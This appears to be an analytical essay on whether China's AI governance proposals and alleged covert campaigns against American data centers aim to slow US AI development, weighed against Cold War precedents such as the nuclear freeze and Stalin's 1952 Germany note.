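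In the same speech, whose full text is Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, he made four recommendations:

- Openness: countries should encourage open-source AI and share the technology.
- Safety: they should keep AI under human control.
- Culture: AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations.
- Governance: states should align their rules and technical standards in a global framework, with an important role for the United Nations.

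Xi included a demand on Washington in his appeal for AI safety. Right after calling for human control, he asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Fortune (2026) reported this as a familiar Chinese objection and set it beside the American-led restrictions that keep China from some of the most advanced technologies. MIRI's memo quotes the sentence about human control but stops just before the complaint. An American who read only the memo would think that Xi had made a plain request for safety. Hearing only the complaint would also mislead, by suggesting that he had come to Shanghai to talk about chips.

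He wanted AI to gallop "with both speed and stability", boasted of China's own AI industry, and did not ask anyone to slow down.

Two earlier statements come closer to a call for restraint. In 2023 Zhang Jun said mankind should be able to press a stop button, but he was talking about control over systems that already exist, which he wanted tested throughout their life cycle. At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned about reckless competition among countries, which sounds like a complaint about the race itself. But he proposed robust rules under the United Nations as the remedy, and he didn't say what the rules should limit.

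| Text | What it would ask of Washington | Limit on training or capability | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Fewer technology restrictions; support for a UN institution | None | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Cooperation on infrastructure, open-source AI, standards and risk assessment | None | None |
| WAICO, proposed 2025 and established 2026 | Membership, if it wishes | None in Xi's account | Depends on what members agree |
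| Xi's Shanghai speech, 2026 | A narrower use of national security; a framework by consensus | None | None |

Much of what Xi proposed is aimed at developing countries. DW singled out his statement that no one country should dominate AI and his promise of fair access for poorer countries. Xi also warned of "new historical injustice", a phrase likely to appeal to former colonies. He offered 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI centers with six regional and international groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

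These are modest gifts, since a thousand places a year is about seven for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations. But access wins more goodwill than a ban would, because a government with no advanced laboratory of its own can point to a training course or a flood warning, while a slowdown in California would give it little to show its citizens.

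### Which declarations each side signed

China's own proposals show what Beijing would write if nobody else had to agree, so the evidence of what it will accept is in declarations negotiated with other governments. The nine most relevant declarations all date from 2023 or later. Three came from the REAIM conferences on responsible military AI, and the other six are about civilian AI.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
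|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | US-led UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Led | Co-sponsored |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement, Seoul AI summit | Signed | Did not sign |
| July 2024 | Chinese-led UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity | Co-sponsored | Led |
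| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, Paris | Did not sign | Signed |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

None of these texts is legally binding, and none requires a pause or limits what companies may build. Governments can ignore a summit declaration without breaking the law, and UN General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Bletchley both countries acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, and promised to cooperate on the problem.

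The Paris summit is the only case in which Beijing signed and Washington refused. The statement called for open, inclusive and ethical AI, a narrower gap between rich and poor countries, and markets not dominated by a few firms, but it set no limits on frontier models. Vice President JD Vance argued in his speech there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. China came away looking like the more cooperative power, which is the result such a maneuver is meant to produce. But France, as host, had led the drafting, so Beijing had not designed the statement to put Washington in that position. Britain also declined to sign, partly because it thought the text too thin on national security, and nobody took that as proof that the British were hostile to cooperation.

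The Seoul statement of May 2024 is harder for the critics to explain. In it, ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would become severe without further safeguards. Of the civilian texts in the table, this one came closest to the idea of a ceiling, and the companies nearest to any such threshold were American. If China had wanted to slow them, it should have been eager to sign, but it stayed out, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did join a parallel set of pledges, in which companies from both sides said they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

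Beijing may have stayed away because thresholds agreed among American allies could later have served as standards for judging Chinese models, or because it generally prefers the United Nations, where it has more friends. Either reason suggests that it cared more about who wrote the rules than about restraining American laboratories. Its response to the military texts suggests the same. China did not endorse the September 2024 blueprint, which included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi agreed to much the same principle directly with President Biden.

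China signed or supported six of the nine texts, and the United States seven. Six is a low number for a government suspected of supporting such texts to win easy praise.

### Slowing the leader or catching up with it

China's proposals do not fit the simplest version of the American charge, that China proposes limits in order to hold the United States back. Beijing asks the United States, which leads in AI, to sell its chips, share its technology and let more countries help write the rules, whereas the Stockholm petitioners asked it to give up the atomic weapons in which it then led.

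Those requests would still hurt the United States more than China. If Washington lifted its export controls, American chipmakers would gain sales, but the country would lose one of its main means of staying ahead, and China would give up nothing comparable. So *r* is greater than *p* here too, even though the requests would put no new limit on American capabilities. The texts best fit the suspicion that China wants to speed up its own progress.

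The attack on technology restrictions could work as a joker clause, one put in so that Washington has to refuse. An American president who wanted a safety agreement could hardly sign one that condemned his own export controls. But China did not insist on the clause when it needed American support. The resolution it brought to the General Assembly in July 2024 contained a much softer version of the complaint, a call for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. The United States co-sponsored the text, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus. Beijing seems to have wanted agreement on that occasion, at least, since a government that wanted a refusal would have kept the harsher language.

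Critics can fairly reply that a vague framework may become stricter later. The 1992 climate convention set no binding emissions cuts, but five years later the Kyoto Protocol imposed them on rich countries and not on China. A world AI body in which developing countries held most of the votes could move in the same direction. But the United States never ratified Kyoto, and it could stay out of an AI treaty just as easily. Xi also asked for a consensus-based framework, which would make it hard to impose anything on Washington.

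China may still hope that Americans will slow their own companies down. That would not require a treaty, or even a proposal. It would depend on what Americans came to believe about AI, and on whether Beijing could influence those beliefs.

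## Foreign influence on the rival's protest movements

In the early 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of using the nuclear freeze movement to hold back American arms. Some now accuse China of using the campaign against data centers, where companies train and run AI, to hold back American AI.

The accusation depends on four conditions. The foreign government has to want the movement to succeed, reach it with agents, money or propaganda, and make it noticeably stronger than it would have been anyway. The movement then has to change policy. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, there would be a 24 percent chance that all four held.

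Most evidence concerns the first two links, because investigators can catch a spy or a fake account. The effect on the movement is much harder to establish, since that requires guessing what people would have done without foreign involvement.

### Moscow and the nuclear freeze

The freeze proposal came from Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* (1980) asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. That November, freeze measures passed in eight of the nine states that voted on them.

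A month before those votes, *Reader's Digest* published John Barron's article "The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'". Barron, who had written books about the KGB, the Soviet security service, presented the freeze as a triumph of Soviet active measures, Moscow's term for covert and semi-covert influence work such as front groups, forgeries and planted stories. He stressed that American organizers held their first national strategy conference, with two Soviet officials present, in March 1981, the month after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called for a missile freeze.

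President Ronald Reagan went further at his press conference on November 11, 1982. He said there was no question that "foreign agents" had been sent "to help instigate and help create" the movement. When reporters asked for evidence, White House aides pointed to published articles, including Barron's.

Edward O'Malley, who ran the FBI's intelligence division, had already testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July. He described persistent Soviet efforts to influence the American peace movement through KGB officers and through the American Communist Party and its allies, but he did not say that Moscow ran the freeze movement. Representative Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the committee, concluded that the hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the movement. Reagan's supporters could cite the same testimony, because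 O'Malley had confirmed that Soviet agents were trying to influence the peace movement.

The FBI said publicly in March 1983 that it did not believe the Soviets had come to dominate the peace and freeze movements, or that they directly controlled or manipulated them.

Soviet intent is easy to establish. A freeze would have stopped the new American missiles bound for Western Europe and left in place the Soviet missiles already aimed at it. The Soviet government was much less supportive of peace activists at home. In the summer of 1982 it harassed an independent peace group in Moscow and put one of the group's founders in a psychiatric hospital.

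Contact is also documented. Officials attended the conference, and American Communists and the US Peace Council, an affiliate of the World Peace Council, belonged to the coalition that organized the New York rally.

But Barron's chronology doesn't support the claim that Moscow created the movement. Forsberg's *Call* was circulating in 1980, and voters in western Massachusetts endorsed a freeze that November, three months before Brezhnev's speech. The movement's supporters also generally had different aims from Moscow's. Large majorities of Americans favored a freeze in polls, but support fell sharply when pollsters added that it might leave the Soviet Union ahead.

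The FBI's finding does not rule out smaller effects, since a group can influence a coalition without dominating it. Communists on a rally committee might, for example, have kept criticism of Soviet missiles out of a leaflet. That would be far less influence than instigating a movement that won statewide votes.

The effect on policy was also limited. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weakened one in May 1983, but the Senate refused to follow. The American missiles began arriving in Europe that November. Reagan softened his language about nuclear war during these years, and the movement may have contributed to that, but the influence would have come from American voters.

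### The prosecution of W. E. B. Du Bois

Thirty years earlier, the Justice Department had tried to prove in court that an American peace group was working for a foreign power. In February 1951 a federal grand jury indicted W. E. B. Du Bois, then 82, and four colleagues at the Peace Information Center, a small New York office that had circulated the Stockholm Appeal. They were charged with failing to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law that requires people who do political work for a foreign principal to disclose it. Du Bois faced up to five years in prison.

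The government said that the center was an agent of the international peace committee in Paris. At the trial in November, prosecutors could show that both organizations existed and had promoted the same petition, but not that the Americans had acted under the committee's direction. The judge ordered an acquittal before the defense had presented its case, because a jury would have had to guess at that connection.

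The government mistakenly treated agreement with a foreign organization as proof of working for one. Du Bois lost lecture invitations and spent much of the year raising money for his defense, and the State Department then denied him a passport for most of the 1950s. The case also let Soviet propagandists write about a famous Black scholar in handcuffs, which helped them more than anything his office had done with the petition.

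### Covert Chinese posts about electricity bills

The best evidence of a covert Chinese campaign against American data centers is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 10, 2026). The company had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in the People's Republic of China (PRC). Their users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese and used software to hide their location, since OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China.

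OpenAI named the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators asked for short English comments and images in the voices of ordinary Americans. They also asked for comic strips about the prices set at a power grid operator's auctions, based on a story in a real regional newspaper. The message was that data centers and AI were pushing up demand for electricity and that households were paying for it. Fake accounts then posted the results on X, next to links to real news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centers.

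The operators probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. Data centers were only part of their work. They asked ChatGPT for insults to post at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write them. They also posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage a YouTube interviewer to show America's "dark side", and had ChatGPT polish internal work reports. One report set out a plan for Facebook that included believable everyday personas, paid advertising, and backup accounts in case Facebook detected the operation.

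The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. Its users specified that the cartoons should include Trump but not Xi. One user called his accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for coordinated commenters who flood a website. The users' vocabulary resembled that of people connected with China's police, but OpenAI couldn't establish whom they worked for. OpenAI also linked the users to a network of fake X accounts whose owners falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data.

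OpenAI put the campaign in Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category One means the posts stayed on a single platform and showed no sign of spreading beyond the operation itself. Most got little or no visible response. OpenAI had a commercial reason to portray critics of data centers as dupes of Beijing, so its finding that the campaign failed is more credible than the same finding from a critic of the company.

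It is less clear who wanted the campaign. A contractor's work for provincial clients is weak evidence of a decision by China's leaders. In NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, broadcast the same day, Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said of a coordinated Chinese effort against data centers, "We haven't found much." *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) also cites Linvill's argument that a government serious about such an operation probably wouldn't run it on OpenAI's own product. That argument is weakened by an earlier case in which OpenAI caught a user associated with Chinese law enforcement planning influence operations on ChatGPT, which suggests that official operators can be careless.

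OpenAI compared the campaign to one from 2022, in which pro-Chinese fake accounts attacked a planned rare earths plant in Texas. China dominates the processing of these metals, which are used in electronics and weapons, and the plant would have competed with it. If the comparison is right, the motive was to hurt a competing industry, and people in Beijing could have had that motive without holding any opinion about the dangers of AI.

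In late August, X announced a larger investigation. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reported that the company had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy in a way that could manipulate the debate. The discovery may not be entirely new, since TechSpot noticed that at least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's report.

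Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who founded a nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards, soon confused the two figures, telling Deseret News (2026) that the number of accounts was "not just 200; it's probably 200,000". The larger number covers every subject the accounts posted about. Stewart thinks China decided it could win the AI race by turning Americans against data centers, but X's figures don't show that leaders at the top of the Chinese state made such a decision.

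None of the examples from the covert accounts warned that AI might escape human control or kill people, which matters for the wider dispute over China's warnings. The posts that OpenAI and X described were about electricity prices, strain on the power grid and greedy data center operators. The other complaints were about tariffs and stolen user data.

The posts support the claim that some Chinese operators want to obstruct American AI, but give almost no support to the claim that China covertly spreads fear of AI. Operators with false names could have written about extinction as easily as about utility bills. They probably chose bills because Americans were already angry about them, and a person can oppose a data center for that reason while thinking AI is harmless or useless. Two clusters are a small sample, and other operators may use different material. But tying Xi's warnings about loss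 of control to a covert campaign requires evidence that someone in China has run one on that subject.

### State media and the House committee's reply

Some Chinese criticism of American data centers appears openly in English-language state media. Lyman (2026), in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, a report for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, collected examples. In October 2025 the broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for a jump in American energy prices, and in March 2026 China Daily ran an article on soaring electricity bills. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was subsidizing up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers. Lyman thinks this contrast reveals that the criticism is part of an influence operation.

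It does suggest that Beijing's editors are not worried about data centers as such. But newspapers also report a rival's troubles because their readers enjoy them. A study by the research company Alethea, which Masley summarizes, found about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media combined in the first half of 2026, a small fraction of their AI coverage. Much of the Chinese material was boasting that seemed meant for readers at home. Russia used the subject more aggressively, and one Russian-linked group invented stories about data centers in Armenia.

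John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in a statement on the day of OpenAI's report that Americans had legitimate questions about data centers and deserved answers (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting an open society. He distinguished state media, which he said were openly trying to divide Americans, from "some elements in China" that were using more disguised methods to the same end. He promised to keep investigating. The committee also reported, accurately in substance, that the covert posts had drawn no real audience, and mentioned that China had just announced a $295 billion plan for its own data centers.

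That is a defensible reading of the first two links, and Moolenaar did not claim to have evidence for the others.

### Neville Singham's money and the $23.6 billion

Most of Lyman's case is about money. Neville Roy Singham is an American Marxist who sold his software consultancy in 2017 and lives in Shanghai. According to the tax filings Lyman relies on, Singham channeled about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. The New York Times reported in 2023 that his network worked closely with Chinese state media and published material that followed Beijing's positions. Groups in the network supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an antiwar organization that Singham's wife co-founded and that campaigns against data centers.

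Masley, who writes about AI and the environment and is the most thorough critic of Lyman's report, accepts that the network is aligned with the Chinese Communist Party but argues that it had little effect. Its articles about data centers date mostly from mid-2025 or later, and by then local opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. He couldn't find a talking point that the network had introduced.

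Lyman also cites a much larger sum, more than $2 billion that foreign-linked charities gave to American advocacy groups. The main donors are European, among them the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Geneva-based Oak Foundation. Masley points out that the money mostly covers a decade of grants for climate, conservation and other causes, much of it from before the data center boom. Lyman connects Oak to China through grants to make China's overseas infrastructure program less polluting, but funding a shift away from coal plants is not a suspicious favor to Beijing.

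Yet Senator Tom Cotton cited the $2 billion in support in a June letter, published by his office, that asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on data centers. He attributed the campaign to a network led by the Chinese Communist Party, so a reader could easily mistake European climate grants for Chinese money.

The institute's second report, also by Lyman, looked for effects on actual projects. It examined 21 local campaigns involving the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist-Leninist party whose leaders overlap heavily with the managers of Singham's nonprofits. The institute says campaigns in which the party was a "critical mobilizer" delayed, shrank or blocked about $23.6 billion in investment. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op* lists the five projects that make up the total.

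| Project | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | The village called it "not feasible" and the developer withdrew |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | The county paused permits for data centers |
| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | The city council voted 7–0 against annexing the land |
| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | The city council rejected it 7–0 |
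| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Google withdrew just before a council vote it was set to lose |

DeForest accounts for just over half of the money. Masley says an ordinary residents' group led the opposition there, with the PSL in support, and that a local news investigation into secrecy agreements also hurt the project. The Tucson project moved to land outside the city and is going ahead. Without those two projects, the total falls to $8 billion. Masley finds only one clear case of PSL leadership, in Prince George's County, where the party trained residents to canvass and collected 20,000 signatures on a petition.

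A unanimous council vote is also weak evidence of one small party's influence. The Marxist-Leninist party might have brought the decisive crowd to the meeting, but all seven council members are unlikely to have defied their voters to please it.

The evidence linking the PSL to China is also incomplete. According to Masley, the second report doesn't show that Singham funds the party, which broke away from an older socialist group in 2004, long before his network took shape. Shared leaders make some coordination likely, but they don't show whether the party would have campaigned less without him or whether anyone in Beijing asked it to campaign.

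Such reports have continued. In November, Catenacci (2026), in *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center*, described the defeat of a project near Atlanta. The headline put the PSL "behind" the opponents, while the summary under it said a nearby chapter had "aided" them.

Lyman wants the government to enforce FARA against Singham's network, and Cotton complained that no part of the network had faced charges. The Justice Department prosecuted Du Bois under the same law. Singham's ties to Chinese institutions are much better documented than anything prosecutors had on the Peace Information Center, and an investigation could turn up orders or payments that outsiders can't see. But a court would again require proof that someone acted for a foreign principal, and Lyman relies heavily on similar arguments and on articles that two related outlets published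 the same day.

### The Chinese scholars on Senator Sanders's panel

One part of the case does involve fear of AI catastrophe. On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the US Capitol on "the existential threat of AI", and two of the four panelists were Chinese. Lyman called the panel the culmination of an influence campaign.

One was Yi Zeng, the scientist who had warned the UN Security Council about extinction and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The other was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who trained at Carnegie Mellon. Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance for China's Ministry of Science and Technology and is a counsellor to the State Council, the country's cabinet. Both have appeared often in Chinese state media. Zeng has used official diplomatic slogans there, and Xue has argued that American chip controls are counterproductive.

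It is therefore fair to call them affiliates of the Chinese government, and Xue in particular was not a detached observer. Both also have reputations that Beijing did not create. Zeng served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and Xue wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. A senator looking for Chinese experts on AI risk would have found Zeng and Xue quickly. Lyman doesn't show that anyone in China arranged the invitation.

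At the panel, Xue called the AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" in which the two countries could cooperate. This is close to Beijing's position, and he stated it publicly under his own name, so listeners could decide how much weight to give it.

Sanders's policy predates the panel that is supposed to have shaped it. He first called for a moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, after more than 230 organizations had signed a letter demanding one, and he introduced his bill on March 25, five weeks before the Chinese scholars spoke. Lyman sees the 107 days between the letter and the bill as a sign of coordination, but three and a half months is plenty of time for a senator's staff to write a bill. Masley checked the 231 signatories and found two with loose ties to Singham's circle.

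The bill would also ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, which would include China. A Chinese influence campaign that led to tighter chip controls would have worked against Beijing's most frequent request, which is to loosen them.

Capelouto (2026) reported in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that tech industry allies attacked Sanders over the panel. He also reported that a group backed by tech figures had paid influencers to make videos portraying China as a technological threat, so undisclosed money was not all on one side of the American debate.

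### How much of the opposition is home-grown

American opposition to data centers is broad and grew quickly. Masley cites a Heatmap poll from August 2025 in which registered voters split evenly over having one nearby. By May 2026, support was 21 percent and opposition 71. Gallup also found 71 percent opposed in March, including 48 percent strongly opposed. The University of Pennsylvania's surveys, which Walker reports, found lower opposition, rising from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in early August. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap.

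Opposition to new data centers crosses party lines. In an August YouGov survey, 60 percent of Democrats, 48 percent of independents and 33 percent of Republicans said the centers were bad for the country.

Polls can't show where people got their opinions, but the dates offer some evidence. OpenAI's banned accounts were active last winter, when support for building data centers in Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else, was already falling from a high of 69 percent in 2023. Posts that almost nobody read can't explain a national shift of this size. House Republicans cited an estimate that $45.8 billion of projects had been delayed or obstructed in Virginia alone, nearly twice the institute's total for the PSL. None of the five projects in the PSL total is in Virginia.

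Specialists who look for foreign campaigns have mostly found that opposition to data centers comes from Americans. Graphika, a company that analyzes social media, spent a year tracking the opposition across several platforms. In *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, Graphika analyst Dina Sadek said the company had not yet seen an organized or large-scale operation that it could trace to a foreign actor, apart from a network of AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American tech companies and a set of Facebook pages with AI-made images.

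Some of those pages are foreign. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) found that "Indiana Life", a page with 44,000 followers that repeatedly attacked data centers, was run from Bangladesh, as was a similar page called "Kansas Life". Their owners probably wanted advertising money and chose data centers because Americans were already angry about them.

Unlike the freeze, this movement has changed policy in many places. Lyman counted at least 54 local moratoriums by May, and politicians from both parties have since supported more. The fourth link is therefore strong, but China contributed to these policy changes only if the third link also holds. The evidence for the third link is a petition in Maryland and perhaps a few crowded council meetings.

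The theory has led to damaging accusations made without evidence. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality who is investing in a giant data center in Utah, said on Fox News that his team had found two "cells" working against the project for the Chinese government, a progressive nonprofit and a small political consultancy. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. On June 25 O'Leary admitted that he had no evidence of Chinese funding for either organization or for the three people he had named. Fox News corrected the story on air, and all but one of those he had accused sued him for defamation.

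## Talks as a way to gain time or technology

A country that is behind in an arms race may open talks in the hope that the country ahead will pause, or relax its restrictions, while the talks go on. This is the breathing-space argument. The phrase goes back to early 1918, when Lenin told his party that Soviet Russia needed a *peredyshka*, or breathing space, and persuaded it to accept the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, under which Russia gave up Poland, Ukraine and much of the Baltic coast. Eight months later Germany lost the war in the west, and the Bolsheviks repudiated the treaty.

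Talks help the trailing country only if they change what the leader does. If American negotiators spent a week in Geneva while American laboratories trained models at their usual speed, China would gain nothing. The trailing country also has to keep developing its AI while the leader pauses, and keep its gains if the talks break down.

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead in AI and its laboratories stop for six months. If Chinese laboratories continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to two months. But Chinese developers make some of their progress by learning from American models. If a third of their progress came from this and stopped during the pause, they would gain only four months, and the American lead would be four months.

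China could gain more from buying American chips than from a pause. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. If Washington let Chinese companies buy chips equal to another 6 percent of American production, that would be three times what China makes. The proportional increase in China's computing power would be smaller, because Chinese companies already buy, rent and smuggle American chips. A sale is also harder to undo than a pause. An American laboratory could restart training the day after talks collapsed, but Washington can't recall chips already running in a Chinese data center.

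### Stalin's offer of a united Germany, 1952

On March 10, 1952, the Soviet government sent the United States, Britain and France a draft peace treaty for Germany. Under the draft, East and West Germany would unite and foreign troops would leave within a year. The new state could have its own army, but it could not join an alliance against any country that had fought Germany in the war. Western governments were about to bring West German soldiers into a planned European army, the European Defense Community, and long negotiations over unification might have delayed this.

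The three governments replied that free elections had to come first, with the United Nations checking conditions in both parts of the country. They also insisted that a united Germany be free to choose its allies. Moscow accepted elections in principle but rejected the UN's role. The two sides exchanged notes until September without holding a conference. Meanwhile, six West European governments signed the treaty for the European army on May 27, eleven weeks after the first note.

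Historians argued for decades about whether the West had missed a chance. The Austrian historian Peter Ruggenthaler later studied the files of Vyacheslav Molotov, who oversaw foreign policy for Stalin, and concluded that the offer was a bluff. He argues that Soviet leaders expected the West to refuse and wanted Germans to blame it for the division of their country, which would make it easier to build up East Germany as a separate Communist state. Wilfried Loth, a German historian who thinks Stalin wanted a neutral Germany, replies that Soviet officials spent months drafting treaty terms and that the files contain no order to treat the offer as a sham.

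Stalin's words can support either view. On April 7 he told the East German leaders that the Western powers would not accept any Soviet proposal on Germany, and that they should organize their own state. He may have thought so all along, or he may have been reacting to the Western reply from two weeks earlier.

The documents seem on balance to favor Ruggenthaler. If he is right, the note is a poor example of a bid to gain time. Stalin would have wanted a quick refusal rather than long talks, as a government does when it puts a joker clause in its proposal. German rearmament was delayed by several years, but mostly because the French parliament voted down the European army in August 1954. West Germany joined NATO the following May.

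### The overtures after Stalin's death, 1953

Stalin died on March 5, 1953. Ten days later the new premier, Georgy Malenkov, said the Soviet Union and the United States could settle all their disputes peacefully. President Dwight Eisenhower answered on April 16 in his speech "The Chance for Peace". He asked for deeds as evidence of good faith, such as a treaty ending the occupation of Austria and the release of prisoners whom the Soviet Union had held since the Second World War.

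Unusually, *Pravda* printed Eisenhower's whole speech, alongside a long and fairly mild rebuttal. In the spring and summer of 1953, Moscow dropped its claims to Turkish territory and helped to end the Korean War. It did not meet Eisenhower's two tests until 1955, when it signed the Austrian treaty and agreed to release the last German prisoners.

US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought Western pressure had produced the softer tone and wanted to keep up the pressure. British Prime Minister Winston Churchill called for an early summit, but the leaders did not meet until July 1955. Historians who think the West missed a chance point out that nobody tested how far the new Soviet leaders would go while they were still deciding their policy. Skeptics reply that these leaders were too divided and insecure to make a large bargain, especially on Germany. In June 1953 Soviet tanks put down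 an uprising in East Germany, and the Soviet leadership arrested Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, whose rivals accused him of wanting to give up East Germany.

The skeptics have the better case on Germany, since there is little sign that the Soviet leadership as a whole would have agreed to a settlement acceptable to the West. Moscow did make deals on smaller matters.

The Soviet leaders who took over after Stalin's death in 1953 wanted a period of calm because they had a succession to settle and a population to feed. They also kept building weapons, and tested their first thermonuclear device that August. But they needed calm badly enough to make real concessions for it, and a government in that position can have a good reason to keep an agreement.

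### The forecast about Soviet missile offers, 1983

The *Outline* of 1953 distinguished Soviet tactics from Soviet aims. Thirty years later, an American analyst predicted the tactics month by month. NATO was due to start deploying new American missiles in Western Europe in December 1983, in response to the Soviet SS-20s already aimed at it. President Reagan's "zero-zero" proposal had offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped all its missiles of that class.

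An unsigned forecast from about March 1983 is in the Reagan Library's *Propaganda, Communication, Media, etc*, a folder from the files of Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs. The analyst expected Moscow to spend the spring making empty proposals to get Washington to abandon its zero-zero proposal. From the summer, Moscow would make serious offers, with realistic terms on the number, type and location of missiles, but all would require the United States to postpone its deployment. From October, it would turn to threats. The analyst thought Soviet leaders believed that a deployment, once postponed, could never go ahead.

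The folder has two versions of the paper. In one version Moscow *will* start making serious offers, and in the other it *may*. Only one version includes the claim that a new American proposal would be "a grave mistake" from the standpoint of public diplomacy. Reagan made such a proposal on March 30, for equal but higher limits, without obvious harm to his position.

The forecast was largely accurate. In August the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to destroy the SS-20s he would withdraw from Europe instead of moving them to Asia. In October he offered to keep only about 140 in Europe. These offers were more concrete than the spring ones, but they required NATO to cancel its deployment altogether, a harsher condition than the delay the analyst had predicted. The Warsaw Pact's foreign ministers also demanded a delay in October. Greece, a NATO member, had already proposed waiting six months.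 NATO's first missiles arrived in November, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

The forecast was easy, though, because Soviet officials had said openly that they would accept no new American missiles. The paper quotes one, Vadim Zagladin, telling an Italian newspaper that even 30 or 40 would be the same to Moscow as the planned 108. Some of the new missiles could have reached Soviet targets within minutes, so a government that really feared them would have asked for the same delay as one playing for time. The Soviet Union was also ahead in this class of weapon, and a pause would have preserved its lead.

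Moscow didn't get a pause from any of the three approaches. The precedent most useful to American hawks came later, when the American missiles were already in place and Gorbachev accepted terms much better for Washington than those Andropov had offered.

### AI talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue in Geneva on May 14, 2024. McGuire objects that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the worst risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Singer (2026), who favors talks, agrees about what happened in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He thinks the two delegations had simply come expecting different conversations.

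The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the complaint in its statement after the meeting, saying that China had taken a stern position on American restrictions in AI. It described the agenda as the technology's risks, global governance, and other matters of concern to either side, so in its view chip controls were a proper subject for the meeting. The delegation may also have included people who weren't diplomats, since the White House had said beforehand that China's economic planning agency would attend.

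Washington had tightened its controls only seven months earlier, so almost any Chinese delegation would have raised the subject, whether or not its government feared AI.

That November, in Lima, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China got no chips for agreeing. Two weeks later the United States tightened its export controls again, and China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of several minerals used in electronics, but it did not withdraw the nuclear statement. So China has made at least one safety commitment without getting technology in return, though it probably gave up little, since there is no sign that it planned to let a machine decide on nuclear war.

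President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced an agreement to talk again. But neither side signed anything on AI safeguards, and sales of the advanced chips that Washington had licensed for China were still stalled four months later, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

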